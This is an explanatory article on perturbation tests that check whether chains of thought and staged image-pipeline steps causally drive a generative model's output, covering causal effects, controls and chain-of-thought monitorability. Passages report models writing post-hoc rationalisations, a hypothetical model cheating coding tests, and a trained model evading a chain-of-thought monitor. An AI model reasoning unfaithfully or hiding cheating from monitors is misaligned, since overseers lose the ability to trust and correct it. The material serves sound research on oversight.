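# Perturbation Tests of Whether an Intermediate Step Drives a Generative Model's Output

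## What it means for an intermediate step to drive the output

Many generative AI systems build their output in stages. An intermediate step is any state or text that a generative process produces before its final output and that later stages can use. A perturbation test checks whether a given step affected the output. The researcher alters that step, lets the system continue, and compares the final output with the output it produces without the change.

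The most familiar case is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Given a percentage problem, it writes a few sentences of working and then a final answer. Image generation can also proceed in stages. In the pipeline from *Chain-of-Image Generation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2025), a language model splits a request into short instructions. An image model draws a picture from the first instruction, and each further call edits the previous picture according to the next one. A diffusion model, the dominant kind of image generator, instead starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many denoising steps. Its half-finished states are hard to read because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the model refines the whole canvas at once.

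Whether an intermediate step drives the output matters because people read these steps to oversee models. If a model would have made the same decision whatever its chain of thought contained, a person who reads the chain to check the decision learns little.

### Order in time and causation

A model's computation may fix the answer before the model writes any of its chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for text that a model produces after the conclusion is certain. The paper distinguishes this from faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Post-hoc reasoning could happen to describe that computation correctly, and reasoning that affects the answer could still misdescribe it.

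*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives some direct evidence that a model's answer can form before its written reasoning begins. The study tested five small language models on four tasks with two possible answers each. It recorded each model's hidden state at the last token before the reasoning and fitted a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads one direction in that state) to predict the eventual answer. For most combinations of model and task, the probe scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored lower on logical deduction, between 0.69 and 0.88, which was also the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

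A probe result like this shows that information about the answer was present early, but it doesn't show whether the text that followed could still have changed the outcome. Testing that requires changing the text and checking whether the outcome changes.

### A graph with two routes

Causal researchers draw such a system as a graph. X is the input, M is the intermediate step, and Y is the output.

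```
X (input) ───> M (step) ───> Y (output)
    │                            ▲
    └────────────────────────────┘
```

The long arrow runs directly from X to Y because the input usually remains available. A language model, for example, can draw on the question as well as its own reasoning when it answers. A bypass occurs when the process reaches its output by a route that does not use the altered step.

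*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) distinguishes four patterns by which causal links between instruction, reasoning and answer are active. In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the reasoning, and only the reasoning determines the answer. In a common-cause structure, the instruction produces both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning has no influence of its own on the answer. In full connection, the instruction and the reasoning both affect the answer, and in isolation, neither does.

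In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) sorted GPT-4's behaviour into these patterns by replacing its reasoning with random reasoning and, separately, by adding a misleading hint to the instruction. On multiplication, random reasoning cut accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0% and the hint did not lower it, which indicates a causal chain. On addition, random reasoning barely changed accuracy (99.8% to 99.4%) but the hint cut it to 82.6%, which indicates a common cause.

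Fu and colleagues recorded isolation for GPT-4 on a set of school mathematics problems because neither change had a significant effect. But the question itself remained in the prompt throughout, so GPT-4 probably worked from it, which would be a strong direct arrow from X to Y in the graph above. The classification also depends on statistical significance. A 7.1% relative loss of accuracy on one logic test counted as no arrow for GPT-4, while a 1.8% loss on addition counted as an arrow for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A missing arrow may only mean that the experiment was too noisy to detect it.

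### Interventions and effects

An intervention sets a step to a chosen value, keeps everything before it fixed, and lets the process continue. The standard notation is do(M = m), where M is the step and m is the chosen value. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the same notation for models whose reasoning steps are hidden vectors. In that case, the intervention replaces the vector at one step with another.

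The "do" means that M is set to m, not merely observed to equal m. Easy questions tend to produce both sound reasoning and right answers, so the two will be correlated even in a model that never uses its reasoning. Setting M removes X's influence on it, so with the input held fixed, any systematic change in Y must come from M.

The usual definitions of effects come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001. Write M(x) for the step that the model produces on input x, and Y(x, m) for the output when the input is x and the step is m. E is an average over runs or items. When the input changes from x to x′:

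- The total effect is E[Y(x′, M(x′))] − E[Y(x, M(x))]. The input changes and the step changes along with it.
- The natural direct effect is E[Y(x′, M(x))] − E[Y(x, M(x))]. The input changes, but the step keeps the value it had under the old input.
- The natural indirect effect is E[Y(x, M(x′))] − E[Y(x, M(x))]. The input stays the same, and the step takes the value it would have had under the new input.
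- The controlled direct effect is E[Y(x′, m)] − E[Y(x, m)]. The researcher picks one value m for the step and uses it in both conditions.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies the scheme to chains of thought. A high direct effect means the answer depends more on the problem than on the reasoning steps, and a high indirect effect means the reverse.

The direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in linear systems. Pearl imagines a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when taking the drug. If the patient takes the drug but aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is zero, nothing happens, so the natural direct effect is zero. If the patient takes aspirin without the drug, and aspirin alone cures nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero. Yet the drug and aspirin together cure the patient, so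 the total effect is not zero.

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) measures the indirect effect after the input has changed, as E[Y(x′, M(x′))] − E[Y(x′, M(x))], so the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect. For the aspirin patient, this version attributes the whole cure to the indirect route, while Pearl's attributes none of it. Two papers can therefore report different "indirect effects" for the same system without either being wrong.

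Natural effects are easier to measure in generative models than in patients. In medicine, a researcher would have to test the same person both with and without treatment. With a language model, a researcher can run the changed question, copy the reasoning, and paste it into a run on the original question.

### An invented example: 8 and 12

Suppose a question contains figures that imply the answer 8, and the model writes 8 in its intermediate step. In 70% of runs, the model copies its answer from the step. In the other 30%, it recomputes the answer from the question, always correctly. If the step is left unaltered, the model therefore answers 8 in every run.

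| Intervention | Share of answers that change |
|---|---|
| Change the step to 12, keep the question | 70% |
| Delete the step, keep the question | 0% |
| Change the question so that it implies 12, keep the step at 8 | 30% |
| Change the question so that it implies 12, and let the model write a new step | 100% |

Deleting the step does not change the output because a model with no step to copy recomputes the result every time. The first row is the natural indirect effect, the third is the natural direct effect, and the last is the total effect. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total here because each run uses exactly one route.

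The first two rows matter most for what follows. Corruption tests whether the model uses the step when it is present, while deletion tests whether the model can still answer without it. A researcher who tried only deletion might report that the model didn't use the step, even though it used it for 70% of its answers in ordinary operation.

Real models show a similar split. Cox and colleagues replaced chains of thought with an ellipsis, and the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of their 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the answer changed more often, and on one task (spotting anachronisms) it changed in more than 50% of cases for every model. Cox and colleagues treat removal as the direct test and conclude that, for most combinations, the answer does not depend on the written reasoning. The invented example suggests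 a weaker conclusion, that those models did not need the reasoning to reach the answer. The substitution results suggest that on some tasks they still used it when it was present.

### Necessity, sufficiency and redundant steps

A step is necessary if the model no longer produces the output when the step is removed. It is sufficient if it can still produce the output when the information that usually supports it is weakened. In the invented example, the step is unnecessary. To test sufficiency, a researcher could leave the step at 8 and blank out the numbers in the question. In the 70% of runs where the model copies the step, it would still answer 8, so the step is sufficient in at least those runs.

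*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) gives the usual definitions of two probabilities for a cause and an outcome that are each either present or absent. The probability of necessity is how often the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, among cases where both were present. The probability of sufficiency is how often supplying the cause would have produced the outcome, among cases where both were absent.

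These definitions depend on what "without the cause" means. In the invented example, the probability of necessity is 0.7 if the phrase means that the step reads 12, and 0 if it means that there is no step. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the necessity of a step by replacing it with an incorrect or corrupted variant. The paper's estimation procedure, however, removes the step's content and has a model write a continuation that differs in meaning. This is closer to deletion, which can give a different result from replacement.

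Their test for sufficiency is also looser than their definition. The definition covers only cases where the answer would otherwise have been wrong, but the test counts a chain as sufficient whenever it leads to the right answer. A chain therefore passes even if the model could have answered the question without it.

Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose two sentences in a chain of thought both state the intermediate result 8, and the model can read it from either but cannot recompute it. Deleting either sentence alone leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting both prevents the model from reaching it. A test that removes one step at a time will therefore find each sentence unnecessary. Low scores for individual steps do not imply a low score for the group.

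One remedy is to delete steps cumulatively and retest after each deletion. Yu and colleagues do this until every remaining step passes their test of necessity. On a set of school mathematics problems, one version of the method cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Most of the original steps were evidently dispensable, although the order of testing may affect which step of a redundant pair remains.

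### The parts of a test

In any perturbation test, the researcher chooses which step to alter, how to alter it, what to hold fixed, what to let the system regenerate, and what to measure. Results from different tests are comparable only to the extent that these choices match.

| Test | Alteration | Held fixed | Regenerated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues, adding mistakes | One sentence becomes a mistaken version of itself | Question and earlier sentences | Later sentences and answer | Whether the answer matches the original |
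| Cox and colleagues, removal | An ellipsis replaces the whole chain | Question | Answer | Whether the answer flips |
| Yu and colleagues, necessity | A different continuation replaces one step | Question and earlier steps | Later steps | Share of continuations that a checking model accepts |

A researcher who changes an intermediate step must also decide whether to keep the text after it, a choice that is easy to overlook. Suppose the researcher changes an 8 to a 12. If the later sentences stay, the model can still get the 8 from any that repeat it. If the model rewrites those sentences, it may correct the error, which is called repair. The answer may be 8 in both cases, but for different reasons.

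Whether a step appears to drive the output also depends on how change is measured. Comparing answers directly can detect a change from one wrong answer to another, which a comparison of accuracy would miss. Some definitions require more than a changed output. For example, Kim and colleagues count a step as causally relevant only if its own contribution persists to the final image.

### Controls

A changed output is evidence that a step drives the output only if the output changes more often than it would without the perturbation. Most generative models sample at random, so the minimum control is to rerun the model with nothing altered. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this with a clinical language-model agent, running it ten times on each of 16 synthetic patient cases. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, and across six models the figure ranged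 from 2.5% to 23.7%. Robots can be far less stable. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), three runs of the same control model from the same starting seed gave inconsistent outcomes on 39% to 60% of seeds, depending on the task. The inconsistency disappeared in a check on 100 seeds that also fixed the model's own randomness.

Sometimes a model's output changes almost as often on an unperturbed rerun as it does after a perturbation. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed a closed model's answers about as often as repeating the questions with the options in the same order.

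Subtracting the rerun rate from the observed rate of change does not quite isolate the alteration's effect. For a yes-or-no output, let p be the probability of "yes" in the original condition and q the probability after the alteration. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two altered runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the probability that an original run and an altered run disagree is the average of those two probabilities plus (q − p)². Because the effect, q − p, is squared, a shift of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the probability of disagreement.

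The disagreement rate among reruns of the original can also be a misleading baseline. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.7, two original runs disagree half the time, and so do an original run and an altered run. The flip rate therefore matches the baseline even though the alteration changed the output's probability by twenty percentage points. Running each condition several times would reveal the shift, because the researcher could estimate p and q separately.

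A second kind of control, the sham alteration, disturbs the process about as much as the real one but leaves out the content under test. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares each targeted edit with 20 random word substitutions of equal length in the same stretch of text. *Thought Branches* (2025) repeats its sentence insertions at randomly chosen positions. Cox and colleagues pushed hidden states along the direction that predicted the answer, and equally hard in unrelated directions. The unrelated pushes also flipped answers, at rates that levelled off near 50%, as expected from a model reduced to guessing between two options. Without the sham, some of the flips caused by general disruption might have been attributed to the answer-predicting direction.

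Even a tiny sham edit can change outcomes. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots use facts stored in memory. Exact repeats changed none of 388 paired outcomes, but a sham that altered stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer can represent changed 11.9% of them. Replacing a record with one that held a different fact had no clear additional effect compared with replacing it with one that held the same fact. The comparison between the sham and the exact repeats is limited because the sham went through an installation routine that the repeats skipped, and the robot performed near chance on this task. Still, a researcher who had only swapped the facts and counted changed outcomes could easily have concluded that the robot used them.

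Finally, the analysis should account for the pairing, since each item normally goes through both conditions. McNemar's test is the common choice for such data when the outcome is either right or wrong. It uses only the discordant items, those whose outcome differs between the two conditions. If the alteration makes no difference, each discordant item is equally likely to be right in either condition. The test statistic is z = (b − c)/√(b + c), where b is the number of items that were right only in the original condition and c is the number that were right only after the alteration.

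*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) works through a medical study of 161 patients with 6 discordant cases one way and 16 the other. The size of z is 10/√22, or about 2.13, which gives a p-value of 0.033. An exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives 0.053, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. Fagerland and colleagues found the exact version too cautious and recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result in each tail. The mid-p value here is 0.035, and the test's error rate never exceeded the nominal 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined.

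McNemar's test detects a net change in one direction, which may not be what the researcher wants to know. If an altered step turns 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, out of 200, z is zero although 40% of the outcomes changed. Luo and colleagues therefore report both the net change, (b − c)/n, and the total rate of change, (b + c)/n, where n is the number of pairs. The test also fails if the researcher keeps only items that the model originally got right, as is common in work on corrupted reasoning. No item can then move from wrong to right, so ordinary sampling noise will look like damage. Rerunning the same items unaltered shows how much of the apparent damage is noise.

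## Changing one instruction in an image pipeline and checking the final picture

Images allow an unusually simple perturbation test, because anyone can see whether an altered colour appears in the final picture. Kim and colleagues ran such a test on Chain-of-Image Generation, their system for drawing a picture in stages that a person can follow. They also make the much stronger claim that reasoning is not worth monitoring if it has no causal effect on the output.

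### How the pipeline draws a picture

In the main experiments, the language model that splits the user's caption into instructions, or sub-prompts, is Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the image model is Google's Nano Banana. With sub-prompts P₁, …, Pₙ, the process is:

```
I₁ = generate(P₁)
Iₜ = edit(Iₜ₋₁, Pₜ)     for t = 2, …, n
```

Iₜ is the picture after step t. The first picture usually sets the composition, with grey placeholders where the objects will go. One of the paper's examples has four steps: a layout, two steps that colour specific objects, and a background.

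Three of the rules Kim and colleagues give the language model matter for interpreting the test. Each step deals with one object or other semantic unit. Once a step finishes an object, that object is "locked", and later edits must not change its shape, position or appearance. Every sub-prompt consists of the full original caption, as a reminder of the goal, and the action for the current step.

### The definitions and the test

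Kim and colleagues want each step to have two properties. The first is readability, which means that a viewer can tell what the step was for by looking at the picture. Each step should therefore introduce a single visual concept, such as an object or an attribute. To measure readability, they used a model that can interpret images to judge whether the intended attribute was visible before and after the step that adds it. The score rose from 13.12 to 88.71 for colour, from 8.65 to 74.68 for texture and from 59.70 to 81.13 for shape. Shape started higher because a placeholder already has roughly the right outline.

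Causal relevance requires each step to contribute "demonstrably and persistently" to the final output. If a later step overwrites the contribution, the earlier step lacks causal relevance, even if it affected the result in other ways. For instance, a placeholder's grey is meant to disappear, but its position may shape everything drawn afterwards. The definition therefore works better for individual features of a step than for a whole step.

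The test of causal relevance goes as follows:

1. Take a caption from the colour set of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine objects and attributes, and split it into sub-prompts.
2. Change the colour in one sub-prompt, for example from "red bowl" to "blue bowl".
3. Carry out that step and ask the judge (again Gemini 2.5 Flash) whether the picture contains a blue bowl.
4. Carry out the remaining steps and ask the same question about the final picture.

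| Picture | Score for the new colour |
|---|---|
| Original sequence, nothing altered | 1.35 |
| Altered sequence, at the altered step | 85.32 |
| Altered sequence, final picture | 89.52 |

Kim and colleagues never changed a colour to grey, because the judge might have mistaken an unfinished grey placeholder for the grey object the altered instruction called for.

The unaltered run is a good control for chance, since blue bowls almost never appear unless an instruction specifies one. Kim and colleagues give no sample size or error bars for this test, but a difference of 88 points is very unlikely to be noise. The altered instruction clearly affected the final picture, though it is less clear how the effect passed through the pipeline.

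### Why the final score is higher than the intermediate one

The score rises by 4.2 points between the altered step and the final picture. Persistence cannot explain the rise, because a colour that is absent at the altered step cannot persist. If both scores cover the same pictures, some pictures must have failed the judge's check at the altered step and passed it at the end.

The judge answers yes or no, so the scores can be read as percentages. Let a be the share of pictures that pass at the altered step, s the share of those that still pass at the end, and r the share of the initial failures that pass later. Then:

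```
final score = a × s + (1 − a) × r
```

With a = 0.853 and a final score of 0.895, s could range from 0.88, if all the initial failures later passed, to 1, if 29% of them did. At least 88% of the successful changes therefore survived, according to the judge's scores. A more exact figure would require results for each picture, which Kim and colleagues do not report.

A similar rise seems to occur without any alteration. The original colours scored 88.71 just after the steps that added them, and finished pictures scored 93.31 on the benchmark's colour category. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from two different evaluations, but it suggests that the alteration has little to do with the rise. The score may rise because the judge recognises an object more easily once the placeholders have gone and the scene is complete, or because later edits finish colouring an object that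 an earlier edit left incomplete.

### What the persistence is evidence of

Later edits could finish the colouring because the full caption accompanies every step. The action part of a later sub-prompt should concern some other object, but the caption still names the bowl and its colour. Kim and colleagues do not say whether they also changed the colour in the caption. If the caption still said "red bowl", the blue survived even though every later step restated the old colour, which would be impressive. If they changed the caption throughout, every later step mentioned a blue bowl. This would allow a bypass, in which the final picture could be blue even if the altered step had done nothing.

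The readability scores are slight evidence that the caption can colour an object without the colouring step. Before that step, the judge already found the right colour in 13.12% of cases, while the substituted colours scored only 1.35 in unaltered runs. Some of the gap may come from objects that the caption specifies as grey, or from objects that image models tend to draw in the requested colour anyway.

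A more basic problem is that the system is designed to preserve all prior edits, which Kim and colleagues say ensures causal relevance. In a chain of thought, the answer is separate text that the model may or may not derive from its reasoning. Here, the final picture is the altered picture with more added to it, so the bowl stays blue unless a later edit repaints it. The test therefore mostly measures how well Nano Banana follows an instruction and then leaves finished objects unchanged.

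That is still worth measuring, because image editors often fail at it. In *EdiVal-Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) evaluated 16 editing models on chains of three edits. GPT-Image-1 followed instructions very well but ranked near the bottom at preserving the rest of the picture. Qwen-Image-Edit did well on the first edit and much worse on later ones. Nano Banana did well at both following instructions and preserving the rest of the picture. Kim and colleagues describe their framework as compatible with any image model and show sample pictures made with GPT Image 1, but their causal relevance scores come from Nano Banana alone. The scores might be lower with a model that preserves less of the picture, although an object can change slightly and still be blue.

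The number of later edits also matters, because an altered colour that survives the one or two in the four-step example above may not survive ten. *ACEdit* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for chaining too few edits for drift to build up, and tests models on ten edits in a row. After ten edits, an unmodified editing model scored 3.03 out of 5 for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, and the paper's improved version scored 3.85.

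Colour is also an easy attribute to test. It had the highest readability score of the three that Kim and colleagues measured, and recolouring a bowl does not disturb anything else in the scene. Moving the bowl might, because a later sub-prompt could place another object in the same spot. Position is also harder to judge. Chen and colleagues describe vision-language models as notoriously poor at spatial reasoning, and they use an object detector to check positions and counts. For the version of their paper listed for ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues report that a human study validated their results. This should reduce worries about the judge, but it doesn't address the role of the caption or the lock.

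An altered instruction would be less likely to affect the final picture in a system that checks its own work. The image generator in *Think in Strokes, Not Pixels* (2026) also alternates between written plans and partial drawings, but it can detect and correct a step instruction that conflicts with the overall prompt. If someone changed "red bowl" to "blue bowl" in one step, the generator might well change it back. The altered step would then lack causal relevance under Kim and colleagues' definition, although many users would prefer a system that repairs such errors.

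Several further controls would help to separate these explanations:

| Control | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Change the colour only in the step's action, then only in the caption | The influence of the step from that of the repeated caption |
| Repaint the bowl in the intermediate picture and leave all the text alone | Colour carried forward by the picture from colour requested again in words |
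| Remove the instruction to preserve finished objects | Persistence due to the lock from persistence that occurs anyway |
| Reword the sub-prompt without changing the colour | The effect of the new colour from the effect of any rewording |
| Score the old colour and the other objects too | A clean replacement from a picture with two bowls or other damage |
| Alter shape, position or number, and use longer sequences | A general property of the pipeline from one specific to colour |

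The second control matters most for the claim about intermediate pictures. Kim and colleagues changed an instruction, so their result directly concerns the written plan. If the intermediate picture itself drives the output, repainting it by hand should have the same lasting effect.

### The case for requiring causal relevance

Kim and colleagues write that monitoring reasoning that lacks causal relevance is "meaningless", because changing such a step does not guarantee a different outcome. In support, they cite a study of saliency maps (images that highlight the pixels that mattered to a classifier) and a review of causality in explainable AI. They also cite research on chains of thought for the view that monitorability depends on readability and causal relevance.

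In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) list several things worth measuring, including readability, causal relevance, how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how often monitors catch misbehaviour. They suggest perturbing a chain of thought to see whether the output changes, but say only that a low rate of change "could indicate" a more confabulated or performative chain.

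Korbak and colleagues give a good reason to care about causal relevance. Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer architecture, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token. A model that needs a longer series of dependent steps has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On a sufficiently hard task, some of the reasoning must therefore appear in the chain of thought, where a monitor may be able to catch it. On an easier task, the model can do the work internally and write something harmless. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so, and warn that a benign-looking chain is not strong evidence of safety when the task does not require written reasoning.

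In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) address the same concern by grading chains of thought only on hard questions that the model answered correctly. On an easy question, the chain may be a rationalization unrelated to the real computation. An automated grader scores legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). All five models they tested scored above 95% on both. They infer from the difficulty of the task that the model needed its reasoning, since neither score measures causal relevance directly.

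Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter version of the requirement in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They argue that if someone can replace an assertion with its negation and still get the same answer, the assertion is irrelevant and should not be used. But this is a requirement for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation. They recommend continuing to use chains of thought for monitoring, even though they find them frequently unfaithful.

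### How a step can inform without driving the output

The main objection to Kim and colleagues' claim is that a step and an output can share a cause. Suppose a model's first sentence sets out either an honest or a dishonest way to pass a coding test, selected at random. The second sentence describes the selected approach, but the code depends only on the first. Editing the second sentence doesn't change the code, even though anyone who reads the original sentence can predict what the code will do.

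Something like this may happen in real models. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. They could decode the decision from the model's hidden state with a linear probe, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the hidden state along the direction that encoded the decision, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The written reasoning often rationalised the new decision instead of resisting it. Someone reading it would be misled about why the model acted but might still learn what it was going to do.

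The strongest evidence that unneeded reasoning can help a monitor comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR. METR gave models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether the model had used a clue, based on the problem, the chain of thought and the output, but without seeing the clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had used one and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without a clue. It still caught about 99% when the clue was simple enough for the model to understand without a chain of thought.

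This result has two caveats. METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more often. METR also did not alter the chains of thought in this comparison. The models did not need written reasoning to understand the simple clues, but they may have used it anyway, so the result doesn't show that a step with no influence was informative.

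Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out formally what a monitor requires. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code cheats on its tests. The uplift δ is the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains from reading Z as well as X. They prove that:

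```
0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))
```

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Y once X is known. Any uplift also requires mutual information between Z and O, but this doesn't guarantee uplift. Anwar and colleagues note that a chain of thought can meet this requirement without being necessary for the task, for example if it explains the output after the fact or contains excerpts of it.

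This theory also shows a limit to the shared-cause argument. The best possible monitor can infer everything the prompt implies about the model's behaviour, so if the prompt alone settles the decision, a chain of thought that merely reports the decision gives that monitor no new information. Real monitors can't infer all of this and may not have the whole prompt, so the report can still be informative. In METR's experiment, the clue was a cause of both the reasoning and the answer, and the detector had no access to it.

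Causal influence does not guarantee successful monitoring either. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model analyse code for security flaws, then removed a direction in its hidden states associated with identifying a vulnerability. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. The result suggests that the internal state behind the stated reasoning affected the output. Yet when a jury of three language models graded the analyses using the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, it matched the human label only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have achieved by always giving the most common label.

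Whether a monitor needs causal relevance therefore depends on its purpose. Kim and colleagues describe a layout that contained five trucks when the prompt asked for four, and an extra instruction, "Delete One Truck", corrected it. Such a correction is useful only if it carries through to the final picture, so their claim is right for correcting mistakes. To spot the mistake, the layout only has to predict the final picture well.

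But predictions that rest on a shared cause are fragile. If the output does not depend on the written reasoning, training can change the reasoning without hurting performance. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small model to pass the visible tests on programming problems while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. The monitor then caught only 1.4% of the cheating solutions. They next trained the model to make its chain of thought more informative about its output, without using the monitor's verdicts. After this training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating solutions and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the others. When they rewarded longer chains of thought instead, detection rose only to 3.9%. In models without these induced failures, the same kind of training also made reasoning that affected the final answer more common. Causal influence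 and monitorability can therefore improve together, though neither guarantees the other.

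## Cutting short and corrupting written reasoning

An altered chain of thought does not automatically carry forward into the output the way an altered picture does. Researchers test whether written reasoning matters by editing it and asking for the answer again. Most such studies build on four tests from 2023.

### The four original tests

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained as a helpful assistant, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question and treated each sentence as a step. Most chains had three to six steps. They designed each test to rule out one way a chain could be unfaithful, and did not consider any of them proof of faithfulness.

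| Test | What happens to the chain | Hypothesis under test |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The researcher cuts it after each sentence in turn and asks for the answer at once | The answer was fixed before the reasoning ended |
| Adding mistakes | Another model puts an error into one sentence, and the original model rewrites everything after it | The answer was fixed before the reasoning ended |
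| Paraphrasing | A model that cannot see the question rewords the opening, and the original model continues | The wording contains a hidden code that helps the model |
| Filler tokens | Ellipses replace the whole chain | Extra tokens help only by allowing more computation |

In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owned at least four. The model's original chain correctly reached 7.2%. After the error-writing model changed 24% to 20% in that chain, the original model continued from the error to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

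Lanham and colleagues summarised the results of the first two tests as the area above a curve showing how often the model gives its original answer as more of the original chain is kept. If cutting the chain never changes the answer, the curve stays at 100% and the area above it is 0. Suppose four-sentence chains lead to the original answer 40% of the time when no sentences are kept, 50%, 60% and 80% when one, two and three are kept, and 100% when all four are. With straight lines between the points, the area above the curve is 0.35. Lanham and colleagues calculated the area for each chain length and averaged the areas, weighting each by how common that length was. A higher score means the model gave its original answer less often when only part of the chain was kept.

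| Benchmark | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
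| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On AQuA, the model gave a different answer with the chain than without it more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. The scores have little relation to how much the reasoning improves accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest score although reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, so the chains must have made nearly as many answers wrong as they corrected.

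On every benchmark, adding a mistake had more effect than cutting the chain short. An error can mislead a model that would have answered correctly with no written reasoning, as in the invented example of 8 and 12. But the model also rewrote the rest of the chain with random sampling, which would have changed some answers even without an error, and the scores do not separate the effect of the rewrite from the effect of the error.

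Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. Filler tokens didn't improve accuracy, so Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone does not explain why reasoning helps.

The filler result has not held up in later models. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC, with smaller models tending to benefit most. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 counting tokens raised the Kimi K2 model's accuracy on a two-fact addition task from 27.3% to 35.6%, but only if they came between the question and the answer. The type of filler can also matter. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Fibonacci numbers raised a large Qwen model's accuracy on multiplication by 1.5 points, while the names of animals or colours cut it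 to almost zero. A model that doesn't improve with ellipses may therefore still be able to do useful computation while processing uninformative text.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often each model's answer changed without any chain. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, larger models depended less on the chain, and all models depended less on it when the sums were easier, which suggests that a model needs the chain less when it can already do the task.

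### Scoring each step with and without its support

The 2023 scores describe a whole benchmark, whereas *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives each step a True-Thinking Score. The paper calls a step decorative if it looks like reasoning but has almost no effect on the model's answer.

The score is designed to credit redundant steps, which look unnecessary when tested one at a time. In a post about the first version, Zhao and colleagues distinguish two ways a step can contribute. In the "and" case, the answer requires both the step and the text before it, so corrupting either one changes the answer. In the "or" case, either one is enough, as when a model solves a problem and then checks the result by another method.

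The measurement works as follows:

1. Take a question q, a step s and all the steps C that precede it. Cut the chain after s and append "The final result is".
2. Record the probability that the model gives y\*, the answer it gives after the complete chain.
3. Shift each number in s by between 1 and 3 to produce s′, and measure again.
4. Shift the numbers in the preceding steps too, to produce C′, and repeat both measurements.

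```
necessity effect   = P(y* | q, C, s)  − P(y* | q, C, s′)
sufficiency effect = P(y* | q, C′, s) − P(y* | q, C′, s′)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × ( |necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect| )
```

The absolute values make a step that pushes the model away from y\* count as much as one that pushes towards it.

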